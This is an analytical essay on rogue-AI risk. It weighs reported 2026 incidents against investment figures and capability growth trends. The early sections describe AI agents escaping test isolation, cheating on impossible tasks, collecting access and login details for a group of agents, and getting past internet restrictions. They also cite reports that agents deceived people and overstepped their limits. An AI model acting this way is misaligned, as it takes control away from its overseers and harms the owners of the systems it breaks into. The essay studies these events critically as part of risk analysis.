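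Software can do great damage without being intelligent. In 2017 Russian military hackers released NotPetya, a program that spread by itself from Ukraine to companies around the world and did about $10 billion of damage, by a White House estimate. It could not plan or persuade anyone, but its makers had built it to destroy data. If a fleet of AIs could already get into the same kinds of systems, a hostile aim would matter more than extra intelligence. No 2026 case shows an AI system developing such an aim.

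### Were these rogue AIs?

The incidents meet the two conditions in the definition of a rogue AI to different degrees:

| Case | Outside anyone's control? | Towards unintended ends? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents and Hugging Face | Yes, until OpenAI noticed | Partly: they cheated, then sought access for the group |
| Anthropic's three breaches | Yes, but OpenAI-style escape was unnecessary because the test was online | No: they did the assigned exercise on the wrong targets |
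| Mythos 5 and GitHub | Yes, during the attempt | Mostly no: the goal was assigned, the method was not |
| Medicare portal | Yes, in getting past the controls | Unclear |
| False police statement | Only briefly | No sign of a separate aim |
| Meta's internal forum | No: people used the agent and acted on its advice | No |
| Perplexity attack | No: an attacker set the goal | Not a test of this, as it was misuse |

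Only the Hugging Face attack comes close to meeting both conditions. OpenAI describes agents that stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began collecting access and login details because these might be useful to the group. One wrote that it had "diverged into swarm/auxiliary" work. This is a small example of the resource-seeking that Bengio warned about, but the agents were still trying to pass a test, not to survive or gain lasting power. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, reports no known cases of agents taking egregious actions to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios, although agents given hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits. The Hugging Face attack came later, in July, but fits the same description.

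### An exceptional response

These weak and mostly harmless systems drew a response that few ordinary break-ins receive. OpenAI delayed its most advanced training runs and locked away the model that had led the attack. In September it paused training of its most capable models after an agent got around its internet restrictions, according to the Press Trust of India. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. Anthropic halted its cybersecurity tests in July, and in October it cut off internet access for all internal evaluations until it could confirm that its safeguards worked.

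Politicians reacted too. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry and sent OpenAI 16 questions, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. His subcommittee then held a hearing with "Rogue AI" in its title, where METR's president testified (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), an article by Rep. Lieu's office on his website, pointed out that a human who did what OpenAI's agents did would have committed a felony.

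Congress has held hearings on ordinary breaches, but usually after much greater harm. The 2017 breach at the credit agency Equifax, for example, exposed the personal data of about 147 million people. People who think rogue AI deserves special concern can argue that companies and officials have already accepted their point, since both responded to what the agents might do next rather than to the little harm the agents had done. One of METR's investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last one.

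This shows how people judged the risk, but not whether they were right. Not all of it was a reaction to the incidents. OpenAI says that it tightened its safeguards partly because of what its forthcoming Astra model could do. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* mentions an industry-wide inquiry by the Federal Trade Commission, but Axios reported that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the attack. Both developers have also promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, but this is a limited concession because the arrangement is voluntary and the companies still control much of what the evaluators can see.

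### Faulty tests, assigned tasks and containment

Sceptics can describe the same events as badly run tests in which software took its instructions too far until people stopped it. Each part of that description is true of some cases.

The tests were certainly faulty. Anthropic's were connected to the internet by mistake, and OpenAI had set impossible tasks under reduced safeguards. According to the contents page of OpenAI's technical report, the safeguards on its public products would have detected the attack as unsafe. But OpenAI had tried to isolate its agents, and they found a way out. The university server incident happened during ordinary scientific work, so better hacking tests alone would not prevent every case.

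The agents were mostly pursuing assigned tasks, which is evidence against stories in which an AI secretly hates people or longs for freedom. It is much weaker evidence against Bengio's main worry, which is systems that cause harm as a by-product of some other goal. An agent that will attack a stranger's computer to pass a test has the kind of failing he describes, although attacking a computer is far less serious than risking a million lives. After these incidents, it is hard to put the chance of a minor attempt near zero, but the chance of a catastrophic one is almost as uncertain as before.

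People regained control without great difficulty once they knew what was happening. OpenAI had records of the agents' work, which police rarely have of a terrorist plot, but the records did not help until somebody acted on them. Hugging Face expelled the agents before OpenAI knew about the attack, and the main coordinators had already stopped for reasons nobody has explained.

According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), AI companies' internal agents could plausibly have started small unauthorised operations early in the year but could not have made them very robust. METR tentatively planned to repeat the assessment in late 2026. The July operation was large in numbers but not robust either. ITWeb points out that the agents earned nothing, held no money and bought no computing power, so they were far from able to support themselves.

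ITWeb also warns that those gaps could close quickly, because payment systems for software agents already exist and anyone with money can rent computers. This warning seems hasty, since an agent would still have to earn more than its computers cost while hiding from the companies renting them out. But the July agents managed without money by taking over machines that other people were paying for. They could use those machines only until the owners noticed, which took Hugging Face about two days.

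## Does heavy investment in AI show that it will be transformative?

The July agents ran on computers that other people had paid for, and companies are now buying such computers on an enormous scale. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend more than $700 billion on long-lived assets in 2026, mostly data centres and the chips inside them. Many people think sums like this show that AI will be transformative, meaning that it will change the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did. If they are right, a comparison between a rogue AI and the corporations of 2026 could soon be out of date. They reach this conclusion by three different arguments:

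1. Belief: well-informed investors would not spend this much unless they expected transformative AI.
2. Required return: only transformative AI could earn the money back.
3. Cause: the money buys computing power, and more computing power has so far produced more capable systems.

The belief argument relies on investors being good forecasters, but the cause argument doesn't, because the chips they fund work equally well even if their forecasts are poor.

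### Money in and money out

After reporting their first-quarter results, the four companies planned to spend about $725 billion in 2026, and the total has changed little since. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, puts it at $720 billion to $740 billion in late October, up from about $640 billion in January. The four spent over $210 billion in the third quarter alone, 84 per cent more than a year earlier. Fitzgerald expects about a trillion dollars of spending in 2027 unless the industry deliberately slows down. Some of this money has little to do with AI. Amazon's cloud business accounted for only $51 billion of the $79 billion the company spent in the third quarter, and that business sells ordinary web hosting as well as AI.

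The leading AI developers take in much less. Anthropic's revenue was $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, up from $2.5 billion in the same months of 2025 (Moran, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, 2026). In the third quarter, revenue was about $17 billion at Anthropic and $10 billion at OpenAI (The Straits Times, *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*, 2026). Both companies still lose money, with third-quarter operating losses of $567 million at Anthropic and $10.9 billion at OpenAI (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount*, 2026).

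These figures need some caution because auditors do not normally check quarterly results, OpenAI's numbers come from unnamed people, and the two companies count revenue differently. Estimates of OpenAI's annualised revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year, also differ. Gulf News' *OpenAI regains momentum with record $10b quarter* notes that OpenAI told investors the figure was roughly $50 billion at the end of September, while another report put it at $70 billion. It was still about $50 billion two months later, nearly 20 per cent below the company's own outlook, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). The Standard's *OpenAI trails internal fourth-quarter revenue targets, WSJ reports* notes that Reuters could not immediately verify that account.

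At their third-quarter pace, the two developers together would take in about $108 billion a year. That is only 15 per cent of what the four big spenders are investing, but the two sums aren't directly comparable because data centres last for years and the four companies also sell their own AI products.

### What would repay the spending?

David Cahn, a partner at the investment firm Sequoia Capital, is the best-known defender of the required-return argument. In *AI CapEx Now Hinges on Deus ex machina*, he writes that "nothing short of AGI will be enough to justify the investments now being proposed." AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.

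We can check this claim with some simple arithmetic. Suppose the companies write off $725 billion evenly over five years, which costs them $145 billion a year. If investors also want a 10 per cent return, that adds $72.5 billion, so the equipment has to bring in $217.5 billion a year after running costs. If half of each dollar of revenue is left after the companies pay for electricity, staff and so on, customers have to spend $435 billion a year. As a formula:

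revenue needed per year = outlay × (1 / years of use + rate of return) / margin

The companies will probably spend a similar amount every year. After five years, they would be paying for five years' worth of equipment at once and would need about $2.2 trillion a year in revenue.

World output is roughly $115 trillion a year, and a little over half of it goes to workers. World labour income is therefore about $60 trillion, and $2.2 trillion is less than 4 per cent of it. Other assumptions give different results:

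| Assumptions | Revenue needed for one year's outlay | For five outlays | Share of world labour income |
|---|---|---|---|
| $725bn a year, 5 years of use, 10% return, 50% margin | $435bn | $2.2tn | 3.6% |
| 8 years of use | $326bn | $1.6tn | 2.7% |
| 15% return | $508bn | $2.5tn | 4.2% |
| 25% margin | $870bn | $4.4tn | 7.3% |
| $1tn a year | $600bn | $3.0tn | 5.0% |
| $1tn a year, 15% return, 25% margin | $1.4tn | $7.0tn | 11.7% |

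Five years may be too short a lifespan for these assets. Google told investors that about 65 per cent of its recent technical spending went on servers and networking equipment, which it expects to use for six years. The rest went on data centres, which last from seven to 40 years. If the buildings last 20 years, the average for all the spending is about eight. The formula also applies the return to the full purchase price every year, even after the company has recovered part of it. Equal repayments, as on a mortgage, would come to about $190 billion a year instead of $217.5 billion.

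In most of these cases AI would have to become a very large industry, but it wouldn't have to be transformative. The world uses about 100 million barrels of oil a day, which at $70 a barrel costs $2.6 trillion a year. Benedict Evans, a technology analyst whom Milmo quotes in *‘We could hit a wall’*, similarly compares spending on AI with the roughly $600 billion a year spent on oil and gas extraction. He thinks AI can justify the money by changing advertising, search, software and social networks, and that people can expect this without believing in AGI.

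The last row of the table is harder to dismiss. Customers pay for something only if it is worth more to them than it costs. If they paid AI companies a third of what the benefit was worth to them, revenue of $7 trillion would imply benefits of $21 trillion a year, nearly a fifth of world output. That would start to look transformative. On the assumptions in the first row, the same ratio implies benefits of about $6.5 trillion, less than 6 per cent of world output.

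Cahn was also writing about larger sums than the 2026 budgets, for proposed data centres that would use 100 or even 250 gigawatts of electricity. At the commonly quoted price of about $50 billion a gigawatt, these would cost $5 trillion to $12.5 trillion and, on the original assumptions, need revenue of $3 trillion to $7.5 trillion a year. His claim is fairly plausible at the top of that range but weak at the bottom.

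The revenue may still not arrive. The $108 billion that Anthropic and OpenAI take in would have to grow about 80 per cent a year for five years to reach $2.2 trillion, although other companies' AI sales would also count towards that total. Anthropic has grown much faster than that so far. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses and $131.7 billion cash* (2026) reports that the company's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times what it had been a year earlier. But its quarter-on-quarter growth fell from more than 140 per cent to about 47 per cent in the third quarter.

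Data centres may pay for themselves sooner than Cahn feared. In January 2026, the Bank of Italy economists Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga estimated in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* what new centres would produce if companies used them as heavily as existing ones and chip rental prices stayed the same. They found short payback periods and expected the centres' services to add about as much to American output as the investment itself had. However, some of the rent is paid with investors' money rather than revenue from people who use AI. OpenAI spends more than two dollars for every dollar it earns, and much of that spending goes on computing. The owners of the data centres it rents could make a profit for as long as investors were willing to cover its losses.

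Even if Cahn is right about what investors need, they may not get it. A company isn't more likely to make a breakthrough because it needs one to repay its lenders. Cahn used the argument as a warning, because he thought progress had slowed while spending accelerated. Models have improved a great deal since he wrote (the next chapter discusses how fast), but his logic was sound. Investors have often lost their money, and the required-return argument can show only that they will do so this time unless AI is transformative.

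### What do the investors believe?

Some of the people raising this money expect transformative AI. Mowshowitz's close reading of Anthropic's share prospectus, *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), concludes that the company's core business plan is "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026) reports that the company also wrote of building systems that could reshape the global economy.

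The companies that buy most of the chips talk differently. Fitzgerald counts how often executives mention superintelligence when they present their results, and in October he found no mentions by Amazon or Google. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, justified his budget with a bold forecast for the company's cloud business, predicting that it would grow more than 40 per cent in each of the next two years and could have revenue of a trillion dollars within five to ten. But executives may privately believe more than they tell shareholders, and Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic was trying to sound as much like a normal company as it could.

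An investor might put money into AI even if they think it is unlikely to be transformative. Suppose a data centre will return 60 cents on the dollar if AI is merely useful and $6 if it is transformative. The investment breaks even on average if the chance of transformation is about 7 per cent. Buying the data centre therefore doesn't show that the investor expects a transformation, just as buying fire insurance doesn't show that a homeowner expects a fire.

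Fear of falling behind also explains some of the spending. Google earns most of its money from search advertising, which a rival with better AI could take away. In 2024 its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told analysts that the risk of investing too little was dramatically greater than that of investing too much. Even if this reasoning is sensible for each company, together they can build far more than customers will pay for. Pichai has since said that the boom has "elements of irrationality", as Milmo reports, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, has called it a kind of industrial bubble.

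Suppliers have another motive to invest in AI companies, which is to increase their own sales. Nvidia has agreed to invest in OpenAI, which buys Nvidia's chips, so part of the money comes back as sales. In *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*, a study of what could justify AI companies' valuations, the economist Peterson (2026) notes that some of these companies' investors also sell them computing services.

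Peterson calculated how much revenue would justify the prices that investors paid for shares earlier in 2026, which valued OpenAI at $852 billion and Anthropic at $965 billion. If investors want a return of 15 per cent a year and the companies eventually keep a quarter of their revenue as cash, the two companies would need combined revenue of $2.79 trillion in the tenth year. If investors accept 10 per cent and the companies keep 40 per cent, they would need $733 billion, about as much as Amazon's sales in 2025. The same share prices are therefore consistent with very different beliefs about future revenue. In the first case, about three-quarters of each company's value comes from cash it would earn after the tenth year, which nobody can forecast with much confidence.

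The prices have also moved a great deal. In October some investors cut their estimate of Anthropic's value from roughly $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within about a week, after seeing some of its finances. The company went public in November at around $1.5 trillion, and its shares opened 34 per cent above the offer price, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). If informed investors can change their minds this quickly, anyone who uses their beliefs as evidence has to specify when the investors held them.

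Informed investors can also be wrong. Meta has lost more than $70 billion since 2020 on its virtual-reality division, trying to build a "metaverse" that few people wanted to use. Its managers knew the technology as well as anyone did. AI budgets are much larger, and AI already has far more paying customers than the metaverse ever did, but Meta's losses show that insiders' spending can be weak evidence that a technology will succeed.

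### Railways, dot-coms and who keeps the gains

Investors have overbuilt technologies that did change the world. In 1846 the British Parliament approved more than 250 new railway companies, and about a third of the lines it authorised never opened. Railway shares lost roughly two-thirds of their value between 1845 and 1850. But the railways changed where people lived, what they ate and how far they could travel. When the internet boom ended, the Nasdaq share index fell 78 per cent between March 2000 and October 2002, but within a decade online search and shopping were a normal part of life.

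Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, use the dot-com case to argue that a technology can be economically transformative and still attract too much capital while companies are installing it. Judging AI one layer at a time, they found that as of May 2026 the largest publicly traded infrastructure companies had solid revenue and profits behind their share prices, while some model developers, application start-ups and speculative data-centre projects looked more like a bubble. A crash would therefore be weak evidence about whether AI will be transformative. The boom is weak evidence too, because share prices measure what investors expect to keep, which can be small compared with what a technology is worth to everyone else.

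How much of the gain AI developers keep depends on competition. OpenAI won back customers in 2026 partly through aggressive price cuts, which helped those customers at its investors' expense. Peterson points out that other firms may take the profit if they control something AI developers need, such as factories or distribution networks. If an AI helps to discover a drug, for example, the drug company may keep most of the money and pay the developer only for using the model. AI could then transform medicine but earn its investors less than they hoped. Investors could also get rich without AI transforming anything, if a few companies managed to charge high prices for moderately useful software.

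### What bond markets imply

Bonds provide a test of investors' beliefs that doesn't depend on what executives say. In *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*, the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish start from people's reasons for saving. Someone who expects to be far richer in ten years has less reason to save now, and so does someone who expects to be dead. Either expectation would make people less willing to lend, so borrowers would have to offer higher interest. In the standard model:

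real interest rate ≈ impatience + yearly risk of extinction + (dislike of uneven consumption × expected growth)

The real interest rate is the rate after inflation. "Impatience" is how much people prefer having something now to having it a year later. The dislike of uneven consumption is a number, often set at about 1. A higher value means that people who expect to be rich later want to spend more of that wealth today. If the value is 1 and expected growth rises from 2 to 20 per cent a year, the real rate rises by 18 percentage points.

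Chow, Halperin and Mazlish also compared countries and found that long-term real interest rates tend to be higher where people expect faster growth. When they first made the argument in 2023, these rates were only 1 to 2 per cent in the United States. They concluded that markets did not expect transformative AI, whether beneficial or deadly, in the next few decades.

This is good evidence that lenders were not confident of a transformation, but it doesn't rule out that they saw a smaller chance of one. Suppose lenders see a 10 per cent chance that everyone will be 20 times richer in ten years, and otherwise expect growth of 2 per cent a year. In the same model, this adds only about one percentage point to the ten-year rate. A 50 per cent chance would add about six. Government borrowing or central bank policy could easily cause a one-point change. Khaleej Times reported that bond yields were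 rising in the autumn of 2026, but that doesn't show that lenders had started to expect transformative AI, especially since technology companies were borrowing heavily.

Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi tried to isolate the effect of AI in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) by examining how American bond yields moved around major model releases in 2023 and 2024. On average, long-term yields fell and stayed lower for weeks, for ordinary government bonds, inflation-linked bonds and corporate bonds. They should have risen if the releases had made investors expect a transformation. Andrews and Farboodi interpret the fall as a sign that investors came to expect less growth or to see extreme outcomes, such as human extinction or an economy of near-unlimited abundance, as less likely.

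The result counts against the belief argument, though not decisively. The two years included a limited number of major releases, and other news also moved bond prices in those weeks. Investors may have expected an even better model and been disappointed. People who fear that AI will take their jobs might also save more, which would push yields down even if they expected AI to be transformative. The releases came before the spending of 2026, so bond investors may think differently now.

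### Does the money buy capability?

There is better evidence for the argument that investment helps cause AI progress. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI led by Jared Kaplan trained language models of many sizes and measured each model's error in predicting the next piece of text. The error fell smoothly, by about 11 per cent for every tenfold increase in computation. Developers have since spent far more on computation, and their systems have become much more capable.

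But an 11 per cent improvement is small for ten times the computation, and prediction error doesn't directly measure a model's ability to do a job. A small drop in error might give a model a valuable new skill or none that anyone notices. Developers have also found better training methods and better data, so computing power doesn't account for all of the progress. And companies use much of the new hardware to serve existing customers rather than to make models more capable.

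Some researchers doubt that the current approach can lead to AGI. David Bader, a data scientist whom Milmo interviewed, compares building ever more data centres to "trying to reach the moon by building taller ladders". Bengio told Milmo that progress could stall and cause a financial crash, but he considers this the less likely outcome. Cahn worries that the boom may even delay AGI. High salaries draw researchers out of universities, and companies prefer ideas that will pay off within one to three years, so fewer people are looking for an approach that might work better.

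Money could also run out before the companies reach a technical limit. If the four companies' spending kept growing by 84 per cent a year, it would reach about $15 trillion in 2031, roughly half of current annual US output. The companies are already finding it harder to pay. Google, Meta and Amazon together had $36.4 billion left over after expenses and investment in the third quarter of 2025, and a shortfall of $45.2 billion a year later, as Finance.ua reports in *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the Financial Times. The four companies' combined market value fell by almost $900 billion after they published their results. Spending can keep growing quickly for a few more years only if AI starts to bring in much more revenue or lenders remain willing to wait for returns.

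A collapse in funding would probably hurt AI more than the crash of the 1840s hurt the railways. A bankrupt railway leaves behind tracks that last for decades, whereas Google expects its servers to last six years. Cheap second-hand chips might help researchers for a while, but somebody would soon have to pay for new ones. The spending of 2026 makes more capable AI more likely, but how capable depends on returns to computation that nobody has been able to measure in advance. The cause argument can't show that those returns will be enough for a transformation.

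### From "transformative" to "dangerous"

Even if AI turns out to be transformative, we still need a reason to think it will be dangerous. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from large impacts* (2021) sets out an argument that tries to give one. On this argument, advanced AI will probably affect the world more than other developments do, so it is more likely to alter humanity's long-term course. Other things being equal, developments with larger effects are more worth influencing, and AI currently looks possible to influence, so it is especially worth trying to influence.

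In this form, the argument supports paying extra attention to AI but doesn't bear on whether AI will do harm. AI Impacts also lists several weaknesses. It is unclear what counts as one development, since "AI" covers many technologies, and anything looks important if we group enough things together. Size is more useful for dismissing trivial questions, such as which jam to buy, than for choosing between AI and something else very large, such as making institutions work better. How easily people can influence a development matters as much as its size. Ben Garfinkel, who studies AI governance, has pointed out that people may have had no practical way to influence the long-term effects of the industrial revolution. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, guesses that people will have more influence over the effects of AI, because it will develop faster and fewer people will hold power during the change.

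Economic importance is a poor guide to whether a technology threatens humanity. Electricity changed nearly every home and industry, and it has killed many people through shocks and fires, but nobody expects the power grid to take over the world. Nuclear weapons have affected everyday economic life far less than electricity has, yet they are far more dangerous. Someone who thinks transformative AI is dangerous therefore has to rely on a feature that electricity lacks, such as the ability to pursue aims that its developers did not intend. Bengio's argument about such aims needs its own evidence, which capital expenditure on AI does not provide.

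Commercial success could still indirectly make a rogue AI more dangerous. To bring in $2 trillion a year, AI systems would need access to a great many companies, which would also make shutting down the AI more disruptive. This reason for concern would apply even if AI became a very large industry without being transformative.

For now, the investment mainly makes the owners of AI more powerful. Anthropic had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments in June, before it raised tens of billions more by selling shares. According to Mowshowitz, its founders keep much of the control through a special class of shares. None of this money goes to a rogue AI, so the boom has widened the resource gap that sceptics point to between corporations and such an AI. It also gives people who worry about powerful organisations with bad motives good reason to watch the AI companies.

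The same investment may weaken one check on a rogue AI, its owner's willingness to switch it off. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. Peterson cites an earlier Reuters report of at least $518 billion in infrastructure obligations, about 80 per cent of which Anthropic can't cancel or must pay whether or not it uses the computers. A company with such bills loses a great deal of money whenever it keeps its models idle. OpenAI accepted such a loss when it paused training in September, but Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's prospectus to mean that the company won't slow down unless the rest of the industry does too.

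## How much does the speed of growth change the comparison?

If AI companies do not slow down, their systems will be more capable in two years than they are now. Some people therefore object to comparing a rogue AI with corporations and terrorist groups as they stand today. They argue that we should judge a threat by how strong it will be when a response is ready. Police forces, courts and regulators developed while dealing with organisations that usually need years to grow, so they can often take years to respond without falling behind. If a threat grows much faster, they may be prepared only for the weaker version they first noticed.

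### Growth during the response

If a threat doubles in strength at regular intervals, then:

growth during the response = 2^(response time / doubling time)

Suppose a response takes two years. A threat that doubles every four months will grow 64-fold in that time, while a firm that doubles every three years will grow about 1.6-fold. A quicker response helps a great deal, because in one year that threat would grow only 8-fold.

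Some responses are so quick that growth hardly matters. Hugging Face took about two days to expel the July agents, and a threat that doubles every four months grows by about 1 per cent in that time. Laws take much longer. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the Act came into force in August 2024. GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, is building an AI-powered national defence against hackers, which may take five years to complete, according to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*. Over five years, a threat that doubles every four months would grow more than 30,000-fold, and one that doubles every eight months would grow about 180-fold. Nobody can forecast that far ahead with any confidence, so the formula is more useful for responses that take a year or two.

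The starting size matters too. A conspiracy of five people that grew 64-fold would have only 320 members. An actor with a thousandth of its rival's strength, doubling every four months while the rival doubled every three years, would need almost four years to catch up, and few things keep doubling at a steady rate for that long.

### Google and Islamic State

Some human organisations have grown nearly as fast as the example. Google's revenue rose from $86 million in 2001 to about $1.5 billion in 2003, doubling every six months. Its staff grew more slowly, from 284 to 1,628, because software let each employee serve far more customers. Anthropic's revenue has recently grown even faster.

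Islamic State grew at a similar pace. In October 2012, officials estimated that the group, then al-Qaeda's branch in Iraq, had about 2,500 fighters. In September 2014, the CIA estimated that it had 20,000 to 31,500. Both figures are rough, but they imply a doubling every six to eight months. In January 2014, President Obama compared groups like it to a junior varsity basketball team. Five months later, Islamic State captured Mosul, a city of more than a million people.

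The growth argument is meant to prevent this kind of mistake, since a weak group can deserve early attention simply because it is growing. Islamic State was always far weaker than the United States, and an American-led coalition had retaken almost all of its territory by the end of 2017. But it killed thousands of people in the meantime, and stopping it in 2013 would probably have been much easier.

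The two cases also suggest that fast growth is not unique to AI. They are unusual, however, and we remember them because they succeeded. Many companies and armed groups double in size once or twice and then stall or collapse. Google's revenue growth slowed to about 120 per cent in 2004, and Islamic State shrank once it faced a serious opponent, so a forecast that extended either trend for another five years would have been badly wrong.

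### What is growing in AI?

The best-known trend comes from METR and tracks models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR pays professionals to do over a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and runs each model on the same tasks. METR then fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the time a person needs, and finds the task length at which that chance is 50 per cent. For GPT-5, this was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. The time horizon measures how hard a task the model can manage, not how long it can work alone.

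METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Later estimates are shorter, mainly because they start later and leave out years of slower progress. METR's results file gives a doubling time of about 188 days for the whole period and 129 days since 2023, according to Poleg, who tracks the figures. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on a revision of the data, puts the doubling time for recent models at around 3.5 months. Over two years, these last three rates would produce growth of about 15-fold, 50-fold and 116-fold, respectively. Most of the disagreement is therefore about which past years are the best guide to the next two.

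Recent measurements are also very imprecise. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. At one doubling every four months, the distance between those two figures represents about 15 months of progress. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. (The next chapter discusses the limits of such tests.)

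The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks hacking separately, using tasks such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a website. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that AISI estimated a doubling time of eight months in November 2025 and 4.7 months by February 2026. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, did much better than either trend predicted, though AISI says it is unclear whether they mark a new trend. AISI has only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. A newer version of Mythos Preview also completed two simulated attacks on company networks, one in six of ten attempts and the other in three of ten. Those networks were small and undefended, and the model began with access to them.

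Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It reports that the best score has risen in a straight line since September 2024, by 14 points a year. This trend agrees closely with the repeated doubling of the time horizon, though it looks much less dramatic. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam reports a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the time horizon. By that rule, 14 points a year is a doubling every 4.3 months, and a 64-fold increase in the time horizon would be a gain of 30 points on an index where the best models scored about 160 in mid-2026. The same progress can look explosive or steady depending on the scale, so a 64-fold increase in the horizon does not mean that an AI has become 64 times as capable, let alone 64 times as dangerous.

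| What grows | Time to double | Growth if it continues for two years |
|---|---|---|
| Firm in the example | 36 months | 1.6-fold |
| Google's staff, 2001 to 2003 | 9.5 months | 6-fold |
| Islamic State's fighters, 2012 to 2014 | about 7 months | 11-fold |
| Google's revenue, 2001 to 2003 | 6 months | 17-fold |
| Software task length, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* | 7 months | 11-fold |
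| Hacking task length, AISI, February 2026 | 4.7 months | 34-fold |
| Software task length, *METR Time Horizons* | 3.5 months | 116-fold |

None of the AI trends measures power. Fighters and revenue are resources that an organisation can use against opponents, but a time horizon measures only capability. A more capable AI may find it easier to acquire resources, but nobody has measured how much easier.

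In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Gary Marcus objects that success half the time is a low bar, and points out that METR's graph looks less ominous at an 80 per cent success rate. The reliability a rogue AI would need depends on its plan. If it could make ten independent attempts to break into a computer, a 50 per cent success rate would almost guarantee that one worked. If its plan had ten steps that all had to work first time, the same rate would give it about a 1 in 1,000 chance. Growth in the 50 per cent horizon is therefore more worrying for attacks that an AI can repeat easily than for a long secret campaign.

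Naam's main objection is that the tests exaggerate what AI can do in real work. Using data that OpenAI and Google released, he estimates that AI succeeds 80 per cent of the time on in-house tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Estimates based on the tests are 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. If the gap stayed at 33-fold, real work would lag the tests by about five doublings, or 20 months. But Naam also finds that the horizon for OpenAI's real tasks grew much more slowly between June and October than the test results implied. Slower growth would matter more than the gap itself, because it would mean a longer doubling time. However, five months is a short period, and researchers may give better models messier tasks, which would hide some of the improvement.

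### An escaped system would not keep up

The trends describe the best model available at each date, which is usually a new model, whereas Islamic State grew by adding fighters to the same organisation. An AI that escaped its developer might get better tools and make more copies of itself, but it would otherwise stay as capable as it was on the day it left, unless it could train or steal a successor. Its opponents would keep getting better models. The best score on Epoch AI's index rose by 15 points between June 2025 and June 2026, so a system that escaped in June 2025 would have been about three doublings behind a year later.

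A rogue system might also hesitate to improve itself. *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* argues that an AI, like people, would have no reliable way to make sure that a more capable successor shared its goals. This is a reason to doubt that a runaway cycle of self-improvement would begin inside an escaped system, although a system that was careless about its goals, or had a better solution to the problem, might go ahead anyway. Such hesitation would not slow progress at AI companies, which build stronger models despite the same risk.

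The growth argument therefore works much better as a warning about future escapes than about a system that has already escaped. With each generation of models, a rogue AI would start out more capable. Terrorist groups have no close equivalent, since their new recruits in 2026 are not several times more skilled than those of 2024.

### Can people respond fast enough?

AI Impacts sets out a more general argument, which it calls "loss of control via speed":

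1. Advances in AI will cause very rapid changes in AI itself, in other technologies and in society.
2. People need time to make choices that are better than random, so faster change leaves them with less control.
3. Events could become so fast that human choices hardly affect them.
4. If people aren't involved in choosing the future, it will probably be bad for them.

Like gradual disempowerment, this could happen without any system going rogue, if nobody could follow what all the systems were doing together.

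AI Impacts replies that AI will probably help people respond faster, and that it may not cause very rapid change at all. The first point seems right for some tasks, such as searching code for flaws, summarising evidence and drafting rules. But drafting is seldom the slowest part of making a law. Legislators still have to negotiate, companies have to comply and courts have to hear both sides, and people may not want software to rush these steps.

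People can also decide in advance how to respond to fast-moving events. American stock exchanges halt trading automatically when the S&P 500 index falls 7 per cent in a day, because a meeting to discuss the fall would take too long. AI companies could set similar limits on what agents may do without a person's approval. Such rules keep people in control when events move faster than they can think, but only for dangers that somebody foresaw. OpenAI's alert system, for example, flagged the July agents only after people had missed warning signs for weeks.

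The slow pace at which companies adopt AI supports the second reply. In the US Census Bureau's regular survey, the share of firms using AI to produce goods or services rose from 3.7 per cent in autumn 2023 to 9.7 per cent in August 2025, doubling about every 16 or 17 months. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite a separate survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* argues that another record for autonomy won't by itself persuade American companies to hand over control.

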